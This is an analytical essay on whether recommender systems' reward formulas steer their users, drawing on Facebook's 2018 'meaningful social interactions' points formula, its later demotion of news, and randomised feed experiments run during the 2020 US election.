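# Can a recommender system's reward formula steer the whole population that uses it?

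## The recommender as the controller of a social machine

A recommender system is software that picks, from a stock too large for anyone to look through, the items that each user of an online service sees, and puts them in order. Recommenders fill the feeds of Facebook, TikTok and X, line up the next video on YouTube and suggest products on Amazon. Most of them rank items by a score, record how people respond, and use that record to predict responses better next time. The company that owns the recommender writes the rule for the score and can rewrite it. By doing so, it would seem able to change what a billion people see, and so to steer what they do and perhaps even what they want. Some of this idea has good support, and some of it is close to guesswork.

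### How a platform ranks a feed

A large platform has too many posts to score them all for one person while a page loads. It first runs a fast, rough search to narrow them to a few hundred candidates, according to Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). On X, formerly Twitter, the candidates come from the accounts a user follows and from a machine-learning search of the rest of the platform, according to the notes X published with the code for its "For You" feed (2026).

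A model then predicts how likely the user is to like, reply to, share or keep watching each candidate. These recorded actions are called engagement. The model bases its prediction on how similar users responded to similar posts. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe the classic method, matrix factorisation, which gives every user and every item a list of perhaps 20 to 100 numbers learned from past behaviour. The software predicts a response by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, so a user and a film with large numbers in the same places make a good match. Current systems use the same idea but compute the lists with neural networks.

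Several predictions now have to become one number, and here the owner's choice enters. The usual recipe is a weighted sum:

$$score = w_{like} \cdot P(like) + w_{share} \cdot P(share) + w_{reply} \cdot P(reply) + \dots$$

Each P is a predicted probability and each w is a weight that the company's staff set. This sum is the reward formula. In the version that Twitter released in 2023, a like counted as half a retweet and a reply as 27 retweets, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*.

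Two hypothetical posts show how the weights affect ranking. The first has a 10% chance of getting a like from some user, a 2% chance of a retweet and a 0.1% chance of a reply. Under those weights it scores 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.027, or 0.097. The second has only a 2% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a retweet, but a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.285 and ranks higher. If Twitter had cut the weight of a reply from 27 to 1, the scores would have been 0.071 and 0.025, and the order would have flipped even though the posts and the user were the same. Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us* that platforms tend to change their weights often, and that Twitter had already updated its file once since releasing it.

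The software sorts the candidates by score, with some adjustments, such as spreading out posts by the same author and pushing down material the company has decided to demote. As the user scrolls, the platform logs what happens. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record on more than half a million videos. The company retrains the model on the logs and uses the new model to rank the next feed. Engineers call this a closed loop, because recommendations influence behaviour and the behaviour becomes the data for further recommendations. The logs contain no responses to material the platform never showed.

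None of this makes individual people very predictable. Narayanan put the chance that a user engages with a recommended post at under 1% on most platforms in 2023, and a little over 5% on TikTok. The same systems are much more accurate in the aggregate, at finding what will do well with a large or niche audience. An owner could therefore shift a population's average behavior without being able to predict what any one user will do next.

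### What the formula stands in for

A company wants replies only as a means to an intended objective, such as getting people to come back, getting advertisers to pay, or perhaps making conversation more civil. According to Narayanan, nobody has a good way to measure how a single ranking decision affects any of these objectives. Companies use engagement instead because they can measure it immediately and for every post. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by predicted clicks. It got the clicks, but misleading thumbnails spread across the site, and the company then switched to predicted watch time.

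How far the formula departs from the objective depends on the content and on whose objective it is. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values and compared the answers with the posts in their feeds. X's ranking was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that fitted them. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) attributes this to the ranking treating engagement as interest, even when people engage because a post angers them. In an earlier Twitter experiment, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), users rated the tweets chosen by the engagement-based ranking slightly higher overall than those in a chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But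 they got less value from the political tweets it chose, by 0.18 standard deviations. So the formula can be a passable proxy for what users like in general but a poor one for politics. Neither result shows whether the formula serves the platform's owner, who may care more about revenue than about users' values or satisfaction.

### People as parts of a machine

Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the Web, introduced the term "social machine" in 1999 for a hopeful idea. *From the Semantic Web to social machines* (Hendler and Berners-Lee, 2010) quotes the original description: "the people do the creative work and the machine does the administration". Scientific American's *The Web Turns 20* gives a review site as a simple example. Buyers rate exercise bikes, the ratings guide other buyers, and manufacturers are likely to build more of what the reviews praise.

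Cristianini, Ladyman and Scantamburlo, in *Social Machinery and Intelligence*, kept the term but changed the emphasis. They define a social machine as any machine in which people carry out some of the steps, through an interface that structures what they can do. Examples include an assembly line and a bureaucracy with its printed forms. They stress that these people, whom they call participants, need not understand what the whole machine is doing and cannot control it. On a video platform, the micro level is the participants' separate choices, and the macro level is what the combined system does with millions of those choices.

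They also argue that such a machine can have a goal, using a deliberately weak definition: a system has a goal if its choices do better than chance at bringing about some outcome. An ant colony meets this definition, and no mind is required. A recommender together with its users also meets it, and the goal of the whole can differ from the goals of all its users, as when viewers are looking for something to watch and the system raises viewing time or advertising income. In later work they add that this goal may also differ from the designers' and may drift as different people join. They know of no general method for turning a desired behaviour of the whole into incentives for the parts, except in special cases such as auctions, where a designer can write rules that lead self-interested participants to produce the desired result. They leave open whether the organisation that runs such a machine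 can really control what it does.

Their main illustration, the trouble companies have in containing misinformation, does not settle that question, because a company may be unable to contain it or unwilling to accept the trade-off. Narayanan describes a case where the trade-off was visible. Early in 2021 Facebook trained a model on user surveys to recognise posts that were "bad for the world". The first version suppressed objectionable material, but people opened the app less often, and Facebook deployed a weaker one. Facebook seems to have been balancing two objectives rather than losing control of the system.

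The participants are still reluctant, at least in the sense that nobody hired them. Unlike a worker on an assembly line, a person scrolling through a feed has no contract or foreman, has agreed to no production target, and may not know that there is one. Users ignore most of what they see. Some people game the score. For example, click farms fake early engagement because it wins promotion. Users can also leave, or push back together, as they did in 2022, when an outcry made Instagram roll back some changes to its feed.

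A recommender's population can change without any individual changing, because some users leave and others replace them. De Pasquale and colleagues work through a toy platform with 1,000 users, 495 from one group and 505 from another. In each round, a member of the larger group has a 50% chance of receiving a recommendation, and a member of the smaller group has a 40% chance. Anyone who receives none quits, and a newcomer takes their place, drawn from the two groups in proportion to their current numbers. The smaller group shrinks to a small fraction of the platform, and the mix then stabilizes. An owner watching only the average would see the share of users receiving a recommendation rise from about 45% towards 50%, and might conclude that people were becoming more interested. Real users do not quit after one round without a recommendation, but in real data, too, replacing users can be mistaken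 for changing them.

### Three levels of steering

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, look at the same relationship one user at a time. Their software agent has a set of possible actions, and its reward depends on what the user does next. For each action *a* in a situation *s*, it weighs the possible results *s′* by their probability and their worth:

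$$EU(a, s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid a, s)\, U(a, s')$$

The agent then takes the action with the highest total, or uses a learned shortcut that comes close. The user also makes choices, with different aims, and the agent can influence those choices in several ways. It can coerce the user by removing options, as when a site makes people sit through an advertisement. It can deceive the user by misdescribing options, as clickbait does. It can offer something that benefits both sides, which Burr and colleagues call trading, or it can nudge the user by playing on habits and biases. Any of these attempts can fail, because the user may still do something else.

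All of these leave the user unchanged. Burr and colleagues separate them from second-order effects, in which long use changes what someone believes (the P in the formula, now read as the user's own) or values (the U). They consider these effects possible, worrying and mostly unintended.

Their distinction suggests three levels at which a reward formula might steer a population:

- **Exposure**: what people see.
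- **Platform behaviour**: what people do there, such as clicking, posting, staying or leaving.
- **Lasting preferences and beliefs**: what people want or think once they have put the phone down. A change in wants that the recommendations themselves caused is a preference shift.

Evidence of a change at one level does not prove a change at the next. A log of what the platform displayed is enough to prove a change in exposure. Showing that the feed changed behaviour requires a comparison with similar people who had a different feed. Even a large change in clicks is weak evidence of a change in preferences, because a person with fixed tastes clicks on different things when the feed offers different things. Showing that preferences changed requires asking users, observing what they do elsewhere, or restoring the old feed to see whether the old behaviour returns.

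### What control would require

In engineering, a controller is the part of a system that observes the system's state and chooses inputs to move it towards a goal. Liu and Dean (2022), in *Engineering a Safer Recommender System*, compare a recommender with a car's autopilot. They take four conditions for control from the cybernetician Ross Ashby and the safety engineer Nancy Leveson: the controller must have a goal, actions that affect the process it controls, a model of that process, and some way to observe it. They say they use the language of control to draw on safety engineering, not to endorse mind control.

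A platform has a goal in the narrow sense that it has a reward formula. Liu and Dean think a goal should also include the outcomes to avoid. For the autopilot, these are collisions and broken traffic laws. Hardly anyone has defined what would count as an accident for a recommender, and where laws do apply, the formula may conflict with them. Liu and Dean cite the finding that Facebook delivered job and housing advertisements unevenly by race and gender. Targeting the people most likely to click is hard to reconcile with a legal duty not to discriminate.

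The platform has many possible actions, since 100 items can be ordered in more than 10^156 ways, according to testimony from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2021). But its staff only set a few weights and leave the ordering to the model, which is one reason Narayanan thinks engineers have "very little" control over the effects of their algorithms, even though he grants the platform almost complete control over what it recommends. Both can be true because recommendations are only one influence on people, who also have friends, newspapers and other apps.

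The model is where the comparison with the car is least flattering. De Pasquale and colleagues write the problem down as an engineer would:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, y_t)$$

Here *x* is the user's internal state, *y* is the content the recommender shows, and *f* describes how *x* changes in response to *y*. They observe that companies have not traditionally designed recommenders this way. For a car, *x* is speed and position, and *f* comes from physics. For a person, Liu and Dean point out, it is unclear even whether *x* should include momentary wishes, mood or long-term plans. A platform can predict clicks well enough without resolving this, but it cannot work out how a year of its recommendations will change someone.

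Populations are harder to steer predictably because people pass things on. When Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network, cutting the chance that users saw it by 10% barely changed its reach, but a 20% cut shrank its reach tenfold. An engineer extrapolating from the first cut would have badly underestimated the effect of the second.

A controller with a poor model can still work if it can observe its errors and correct them. Platforms observe users' behaviour in great detail, but they can see very little of users' states of mind. Liu and Dean give the example of YouTube Kids, where disturbing videos got through partly because small children may not realise that a video is disturbing and may keep watching. Platforms usually measure the effect of a change with an A/B test, in which they give the new version to a random group of users, keep the old one for another group, and compare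 what the two groups do. The comparison assumes that neither group affects the other, so if a change makes public debate worse for everyone, the test may show no difference between them.

On all four counts, a platform is much better placed to raise next week's engagement than to achieve an intended objective that is years away or concerns people's state of mind. This suggests that achieving such an objective is hard, but does not show that it is impossible. Liu and Dean base their cases on news reports and consider only the loop between a recommender and one user.

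The strongest answer to the doubt would be a proof that, under stated assumptions, the recommender and its users together reach a specified state or stay near it. A successful A/B test or simulation can't guarantee this, because it shows only what happened under the conditions tested. Some limited guarantees exist. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) proves that a recommender keeps a model network stable if its weights meet certain conditions. However, the stable state also has to be one the owner wants, and the toy platform that lost most of one group was stable too. The proof's value also depends on whether its assumption about how people react to what they see is right, and Liu and Dean could find no trustworthy equations for that part of the system.

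## Facebook's points formula of 2018 and its later demotion of news

In January 2018 Facebook rewrote the reward formula behind its News Feed, the ranked list of posts that people see when they open the site. Internal documents that leaked in 2021 make it possible to compare the company's public reason for the change with the results. In 2021 Facebook also began showing people less news, a simpler change that it reversed in 2025. Both changes affected what people saw. The 2018 formula also led some publishers and political parties, by their own account, to change what they posted, in a direction Facebook did not want.

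### Two reasons for one change

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told product managers to focus on helping people interact with friends and family rather than on helping them find relevant content. He cited research suggesting that passively consuming media, especially video, does less for well-being than interacting with other people, and warned that time spent on Facebook would probably fall. The company called its new target "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

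Facebook had another reason, which it publicised less. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, Hagey and Horwitz report that comments, likes and reshares declined through 2017, and that people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Staff feared that users might eventually stop using Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz relied on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave to Congress. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the company came up with the MSI plan quickly, in December 2017.

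A Facebook data scientist wrote in 2020 that the company's teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they concluded that the spread of video and other professional content was probably part of the cause. In the terms Liu and Dean borrowed from control engineering, Facebook had a goal, a powerful action and plenty of measurements, but hardly any model of the process it was trying to change.

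The two reasons were partly compatible. One employee argued in a training video that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them, so looking after users was also good business. But comments can increase because friends are catching up or because strangers are fighting, and only the first fits the public reason.

### What the points paid for

To make "meaningful" measurable, Facebook gave each kind of interaction a number of points:

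| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Facebook measured success by the total and organised the feed to increase it.

Suppose a photo of a new baby gets 100 likes and nothing else, and a post about immigration starts a quarrel with ten significant comments. Before multipliers, the photo earns 100 points and the post earns 300. If the quarrel is between strangers and Facebook halves their points, the post still earns 150. The multiplier would have to fall below a third for the photo to score higher. The table also gives ten messages of condolence the same points as ten insults.

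Some of the results matched Facebook's intentions. Time spent on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. In the company's tests in August 2018, the change slowed the drop in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. An internal memo also reported that material from close connections was more trustworthy than material from distant acquaintances, and that users found it more meaningful. So the part of the formula that favoured closeness seems to have done roughly what Zuckerberg said it would.

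In repeated surveys by Facebook's data scientists in the summer of 2018, many users said that the quality of their feeds had gone down. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its most divisive posts were the ones going viral. His example was a list of things white people are supposedly guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. If Facebook counted all those comments as significant, they were worth 480,000 points before multipliers, as much as 480,000 likes. BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care had trouble reaching users. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

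BuzzFeed had a motive to complain, since its traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months. But political parties told Facebook much the same. In an internal report of April 2019, two company researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated it had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative, explicitly because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid them but used what worked. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

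These are self-reports, and the Polish figure is one team's estimate about one unnamed party. A party might also find it convenient to blame Facebook for a campaign it would have run anyway. Still, parties don't usually volunteer that they have become nastier, and the complaints came from several countries with different politics. The complaints are decent evidence that the formula changed behaviour on the platform, mainly among professionals who watch their numbers closely. The claim about policy positions, if true, would show a wider effect, since a party's policies matter to people who never open Facebook, but it has the least supporting detail.

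Hagey and Horwitz also cite a firm that found 43% more insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics. That comparison covers the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. It is weak evidence of the formula's effect because the period began before the new formula did, and during a national crisis.

### Downstream MSI and the attempts to fix it

Facebook's data scientists came to suspect one component in particular, which they called "downstream MSI". It raised a post in someone's feed if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again, even if the person at the start of the chain was not interested.

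In a hypothetical case, a user has a 5% chance of writing a significant comment on a post and a 10% chance of resharing it without text. The user's own interactions add an expected 0.05 × 30 + 0.10 × 5, or 2 points, to the post's score. If the user reshares it, 200 friends will see it, and each has a 1% chance of writing a significant comment. The expected downstream value is then 0.10 × 200 × 0.01 × 30, or 6 points, three times the direct value. Most of the post's score in this user's feed would come from comments that the user may never see.

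Posts that had passed through a long chain of reshares also tended to be worse. According to internal memos, misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting the spread of "deep reshares", those that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster. In early tests, reducing the formula's downstream component for posts about civic matters and health cut the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted the reduction for both categories in spring 2020.

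Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending it to other kinds of content. Facebook was already doing so in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. According to Stepanov's memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook was by then using the formula's own score to judge repairs to the formula. In August 2021 it announced that it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content.

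There were many smaller repairs. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists a document with a plan to stop counting bullying, excessive comments and posts that bait people into responding. Another document discusses whether a sticker comment should count for less. Each repair was meant to separate meaningful interactions from others that look the same in the logs.

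Facebook's change to the weight of the angry emoji is the closest thing in the documents to a clean test of a single weight. Facebook had decided to count each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. A staff member asked whether this would fill feeds with controversial material, and in 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of a Washington Post investigation. When Facebook eventually set the angry reaction's weight to zero, users saw less misinformation and less disturbing and violent material. They were also as active as before, although managers had worried that engagement would fall. Other changes to the formula might still have reduced engagement.

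Nieman Lab also reports that Facebook could halve the score of a post that its software classified as bad. This was usually enough to push the post far down the feed, but a few posts had scores as high as a billion and stayed at the top even after their scores were halved.

Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to deal with it. In a memo anticipating the press coverage, Facebook said that research had driven the change, that polarisation in the United States began decades before social media, and that it had fallen in some countries where many people use social media. These are reasonable objections to the claim that Facebook's ranking caused national divisions, but they do not address the narrower complaint from Facebook's own staff that the formula rewarded angry posts and that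 people responded by writing more of them.

### A test on Facebook's link data

Facebook's staff could see far more than any outsider, but reporters worked from only a selection of what the staff wrote. Shaw (2025), in *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, tested part of the account on data that Meta, Facebook's parent company, gives to approved researchers. The data record how often American users saw and shared each widely shared link each month. Meta divides the users into five groups, from very left-wing (−2) to very right-wing (2).

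Shaw wanted to know whether the 2018 change had made the network more homophilous, meaning that people were more strongly connected to others with similar views. The raw data can't answer this directly, because the ranking software shows people what it expects them to like whether or not anyone like them has shared it. Shaw therefore asked whether shares by one group in one month predicted extra views in another group the following month, after allowing for how often the second group had already seen the link:

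$$views_{k,j,t+1} = \beta\, views_{k,j,t} + \left[\theta_t - \chi_t\,|i-j|\right] shares_{k,i,t} + \varepsilon$$

Here *k* is the link, *t* is the month, *i* is the group that shares the link, and *j* is the group that sees it. Within a group, one more share brings θ more views the next month. This gain shrinks by χ with each step of political distance between the groups, so χ measures homophily.

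Shaw reports that χ rose by 117% in the months after January 2018, based on a coefficient of 1.17 on the logarithm of χ. But the exact conversion of that coefficient is an increase of about 222%, so χ a little more than tripled. Other ways of measuring political distance give coefficients between 0.88 and 1.25.

Some of the 117% rise in χ may also reflect the greater reach of reshares in general, since the 2018 formula favoured them. Suppose a share brings 100 extra views within its own group and 60 in the furthest group, four steps away, so χ is 10. If Facebook doubled the reach of all shares, the numbers would become 200 and 120 and χ would double to 20, although the distant group would still get 60% as many extra views as the near one. Shaw also found that the news people saw did not become more like-minded when the formula changed. The 117% rise therefore doesn't show that the amount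 of agreeable news in people's feeds doubled.

The way people shared news changed more clearly. Even among articles they had seen, users became more inclined to share those from outlets that matched their politics. Shaw explains this by reputation. People who think mostly allies will see a reshare can expect more approval and less criticism, so they share partisan material more readily even though their beliefs haven't changed. The model behind this explanation assumes fixed beliefs. That fits the 2020 election experiments, in which altered feeds did not sway participants' political attitudes, according to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023).

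Another possible explanation is that publishers responded to the formula with more partisan headlines, as Peretti's email suggests they would, and partisans shared more of them regardless of what they thought of their audience. Shaw did not study how outlets adapted, so the data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Shaw also compared 35 large news outlets. Those that scored below roughly USA Today's level in a 2017 survey of public trust were shared about a fifth more after the change, and those that scored above it were shared about a fifth less. Sharing of the two groups had followed parallel trends until then, and no similar gap opened in visits to their websites or in Google searches for them, so the news itself or a general change in the public's taste is unlikely to have caused the gap.

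It is harder to tell which of Facebook's changes was responsible. In the same month, the company introduced a separate update meant to favour trusted news sources. The more trusted outlets lost ground, contrary to what one might expect from that update, but it could also have driven readers from fringe sites to the less trusted of the 35 outlets in the sample. Shaw found no sign of this, since outlets outside the sample kept about 88% of all news shares from January to March 2018. The estimate of homophily also rests on only 18 monthly observations around a single date, and the rise took about three months. The estimate would therefore include the effects of any other change to Facebook in early 2018 that affected how links spread.

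### Did the formula favour one party?

Republican officials thought the 2018 change was aimed at them. Brad Parscale, who had run Donald Trump's digital campaign, called "healthy" a euphemism for showing fewer conservative videos, and party leaders complained to Facebook's executives in June 2018. Data on local parties suggest that the effect a few months later was closer to the opposite.

Kevin Reuning, Anne Whitesell and Lee Hannah, three political scientists, collected posts by the parties' local branches across the United States. In an interview with Kissell (2022), in *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility*, they gave these totals for shares of the posts:

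| Local parties | January–June 2018 | January–June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 222,297 | 800,659 |
| Republican | 150,862 | 1,684,586 |

Shares of Democratic posts rose by a factor of 3.6 and shares of Republican posts by a factor of 11. Democrats posted more often during this period, and Republican pages saw no comparable jump on Twitter, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. The researchers estimated with a statistical model that the shift happened in autumn 2018.

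Meta called the finding "implausible". A spokesperson said that the formula had reduced public content such as parties' posts, and that the trend looked more like the effect of a divisive election. The first claim is consistent with what happened to publishers, but it doesn't explain why both parties' shares grew. The second is somewhat plausible, because congressional elections took place in November 2018. But an election alone would not obviously help one party on Facebook and not on Twitter, or keep helping it well into the following year.

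The timing is the weakest part of the case against the formula. Facebook announced the change in January, Shaw's measure of homophily had finished rising by spring, and the parties diverged only in autumn. Local parties may have needed time to learn what worked. Facebook also adjusted the MSI metric in mid-2018, according to documents described by Cameron and colleagues, which would fit the dates better. Reuning said the researchers could not tell what had caused the shift without access to the algorithm. They found a large change in behaviour on one platform, and the formula is a plausible cause, but nobody outside Meta can check whether it was responsible.

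### Turning news down, and up again

In February 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol and years of criticism, Facebook said it would test showing people less political content. It extended the tests that August, applied the policy worldwide in July 2022, tightened it in April 2023 and abandoned it in January 2025. The rules exempted official government agencies and health bodies, and some observers doubted that the company could define "political" well enough to apply the rules, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook plans to show users even less political news*.

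Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, tracked 40 American news outlets from January 2016 to February 2025, covering 5.2 million posts and 7.9 billion reactions. They compared these outlets with 21 non-news pages, including Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League. They first used an algorithm to find the dates when the pattern of reactions to news changed, then looked for Facebook announcements near those dates. This avoids assuming that a policy took effect on the day the company announced it. But they counted 399 announced changes in the period, about one every eight days, so finding an announcement near a given date is weak evidence of a link on its own.

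The size and direction of the changes are more persuasive. These are the estimated average reactions to a news post:

| Period | Reactions per post |
|---|---|
| March 2018 – April 2020 | 1,551 |
| April 2020 – March 2021 | 2,397 |
| July 2021 – April 2022 | 1,793 |
| April – October 2022 | 1,185 |
| June 2023 – April 2024 | 520 |
| April – December 2024 | 633 |
| December 2024 – February 2025 | 1,193 |

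Talaga and colleagues report the fall from 2,397 to 520 as 78%. It starts from a peak, since the earlier period included the pandemic and a presidential election. Measured from the two years before that period, the fall is still about 66%. Around the time Facebook introduced the MSI formula in early 2018, the average fell by only about a fifth.

Reactions to the comparison pages rose by 78% while those to news fell, so the fall was not part of a general decline in reactions on Facebook. News and non-news pages had also followed similar trends before 2021. However, the comparison may overstate the effect, because a feed has limited room and a football clip may replace a news story that Facebook removes. Some of the National Football League's gain would then be a result of the policy, rather than a sign of what would have happened to news without it.

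The outlets posted nearly as much in 2024 (about 604,000 posts) as in 2020 (about 618,000), so the fall was not caused by less posting, although low-quality outlets posted more and medium-quality ones less. Visits to the outlets' own websites, for those with data, declined only slightly. This makes a general loss of interest in news an unlikely explanation, and suggests that three years of seeing less news on Facebook did not discourage many people from reading it elsewhere, though website visits are a crude measure of what people want.

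These results are all about reactions, but Facebook's policy was about visibility. Talaga and colleagues had view counts for only some of the posts. Among those, views and reactions had a correlation of 0.79, and reactions alone accounted for 63% of the variation in views. Reactions are therefore a fair guide to which posts people saw.

Reaction counts are a less certain guide to how far exposure fell over time. If 10,000 people see a post and 2% react, it gets 200 reactions. It would get 44, or 78% fewer, if the audience shrank to 2,200 and reacted at the same rate, but also if all 10,000 saw it and only 0.44% reacted. A policy that took news away mainly from the people most likely to react would lower both the audience and the rate, so reactions would fall by a larger percentage than exposure. The timing and the contrast with other pages make a large fall in exposure very likely, but they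 don't show that it was 78%.

When the policy ended, reactions to news nearly doubled. Talaga and colleagues conclude that only low- and medium-quality outlets gained, but in their raw averages, reactions per post roughly doubled for all three quality groups. Between 2024 and early 2025, the averages rose from 1,027 to 2,257 for low-quality outlets, from 702 to 1,704 for medium-quality ones and from 260 to 561 for high-quality ones. Low-quality outlets gained the most reactions per post. "Low quality" here means the bottom third of these 40 outlets in expert ratings, a group that includes Fox News and HuffPost.

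The data for 2025 cover only six weeks, which included Trump's inauguration. The best estimate for the start of the rebound is 9 December 2024, a month before Facebook announced the reversal, although the margin of error includes the date of the announcement. Politics may have contributed to the recovery, but measuring how much will require a longer record.

### A dial and a formula

Facebook demoted news by reducing the visibility of the whole category, and outlets could do little about it. In the simplest version of such a demotion, the company multiplies the score of every news post by some number *d*, such as 0.3. If a publisher is choosing between a calm headline and an angry one, the same headline scores higher whatever *d* is, because both scores are multiplied by it. The demotion therefore gives the publisher no new reason to be angry or calm, though it may give the publisher a reason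 to post less or to disguise news as something else.

Changing the weights of the formula is different, because it changes which headline wins. The effect on users then has two parts. If *H* is the amount of hostile material people see, *w* is the weight of a comment and *c* is how combative publishers choose to be, then

$$\frac{dH}{dw} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial w} + \frac{\partial H}{\partial c}\cdot\frac{dc}{dw}$$

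The first term is the effect of reordering existing posts. The second is the effect of publishers writing different posts because of the new weight. The Polish party's shift from 50% to 80% negative posts is part of the second term.

An A/B test, which assumes that neither group affects the other, would mostly miss this second effect. The Polish party has no reason to rewrite its posts for a trial on 1% of users. Once it adapts to a full launch, any users still on the old ranking see the angrier posts too.

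Facebook demoted political content partly by making predicted comments and shares count for less on political posts. This change of weights should have reduced the reward for attacks as well as the visibility of politics. Whether outlets and parties became calmer in response is unknown, because Talaga and colleagues counted the outlets' posts without analysing their tone and did not follow parties.

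## Feeds altered at random on Facebook, Instagram and X

Facebook introduced its points formula for everybody, so outsiders could only estimate how people would have behaved without it. Randomised experiments, which work like the platforms' own A/B tests, make that estimate much easier. Since 2020 academics have run them on Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and X, sometimes with the platform's help. They have easily changed what people see, but have changed political attitudes much less, and in several experiments not measurably.

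These experiments most often measured affective polarisation, which is how much warmer people feel towards supporters of their own party than towards supporters of the other. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each side from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They often report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers vary. A change of 0.1 SD is small, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile.

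### Three experiments during the 2020 election

In 2020 Meta let outside academics work with its own researchers to run experiments on consenting American users. The academics took no pay from Meta and made the final decisions about the analysis, and Meta could not block publication of the results. Each experiment changed one feature of the feed from 24 September to 23 December, which included the presidential election and the weeks after it.

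Andrew Guess and colleagues showed people on Facebook and Instagram the newest posts first instead of a ranked feed. According to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), these users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active. They saw more political posts and more material from untrustworthy sources, although on Facebook they saw fewer posts that were uncivil or contained slurs. Their political attitudes did not detectably change.

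Guess and colleagues also removed every reshared post from the feeds of a random subset of 23,000 Facebook users, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). Reshares had earned points under the 2018 formula, and Facebook's own staff had linked them to misinformation. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports that without them, users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less overall. Polarisation did not change, but users knew less about the news, so changing the feed did have an effect beyond the platform.

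The third experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), tested the idea of the echo chamber. The researchers used a Facebook classifier that scores each user from 0 (left) to 1 (right). They counted a friend, page or group as liberal if it scored 0.4 or less and conservative if it scored 0.6 or more. For half of the 23,377 participants, Facebook demoted everything from sources on the user's own side, including non-political posts. The researchers chose the strongest demotion that would not leave some people with a nearly empty feed.

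Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what the treated group saw (92 of 255 posts in a typical day), compared with 53.7% (143 of 267) for the comparison group, which had the normal feed. Sources with no clear leaning filled more of the gap than opposing sources did. Uncivil posts fell from 3.15% to 2.81% of views, and posts from accounts that repeatedly shared misinformation fell from 0.76% to 0.55%. Time spent on Facebook barely changed.

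Nyhan and colleagues then compared the two groups on eight measures, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimated effects were no larger than 0.03 SD, and they could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on any measure. They also estimated effects for particular kinds of user, such as strong ideologues or people who had seen a lot of political content, and none of the 272 estimates was statistically significant.

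Such a large change in exposure may have done so little because most of the missing posts were not political. About 6.9% of what the median Facebook user sees is about politics. If that share also applied to the 51 like-minded posts that a treated user lost each day, only three or four of them were political. Someone who also watches television and talks to friends might not notice the loss. Nyhan and colleagues add that persuading people is hard during a presidential campaign, and that removing like-minded material may reduce polarisation less than adding more would increase it. For ethical reasons, they tested only removal.

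### The feed that changed during the experiment

The researchers compared each altered feed with Facebook's normal one, but Facebook was also changing the normal one. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures intended to limit the spread of misinformation about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues argue that these changes could mislead readers of the study of chronological feeds. That study found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% after the election. They conclude that the emergency measures may account for a considerable part of the ranked feed's advantage.

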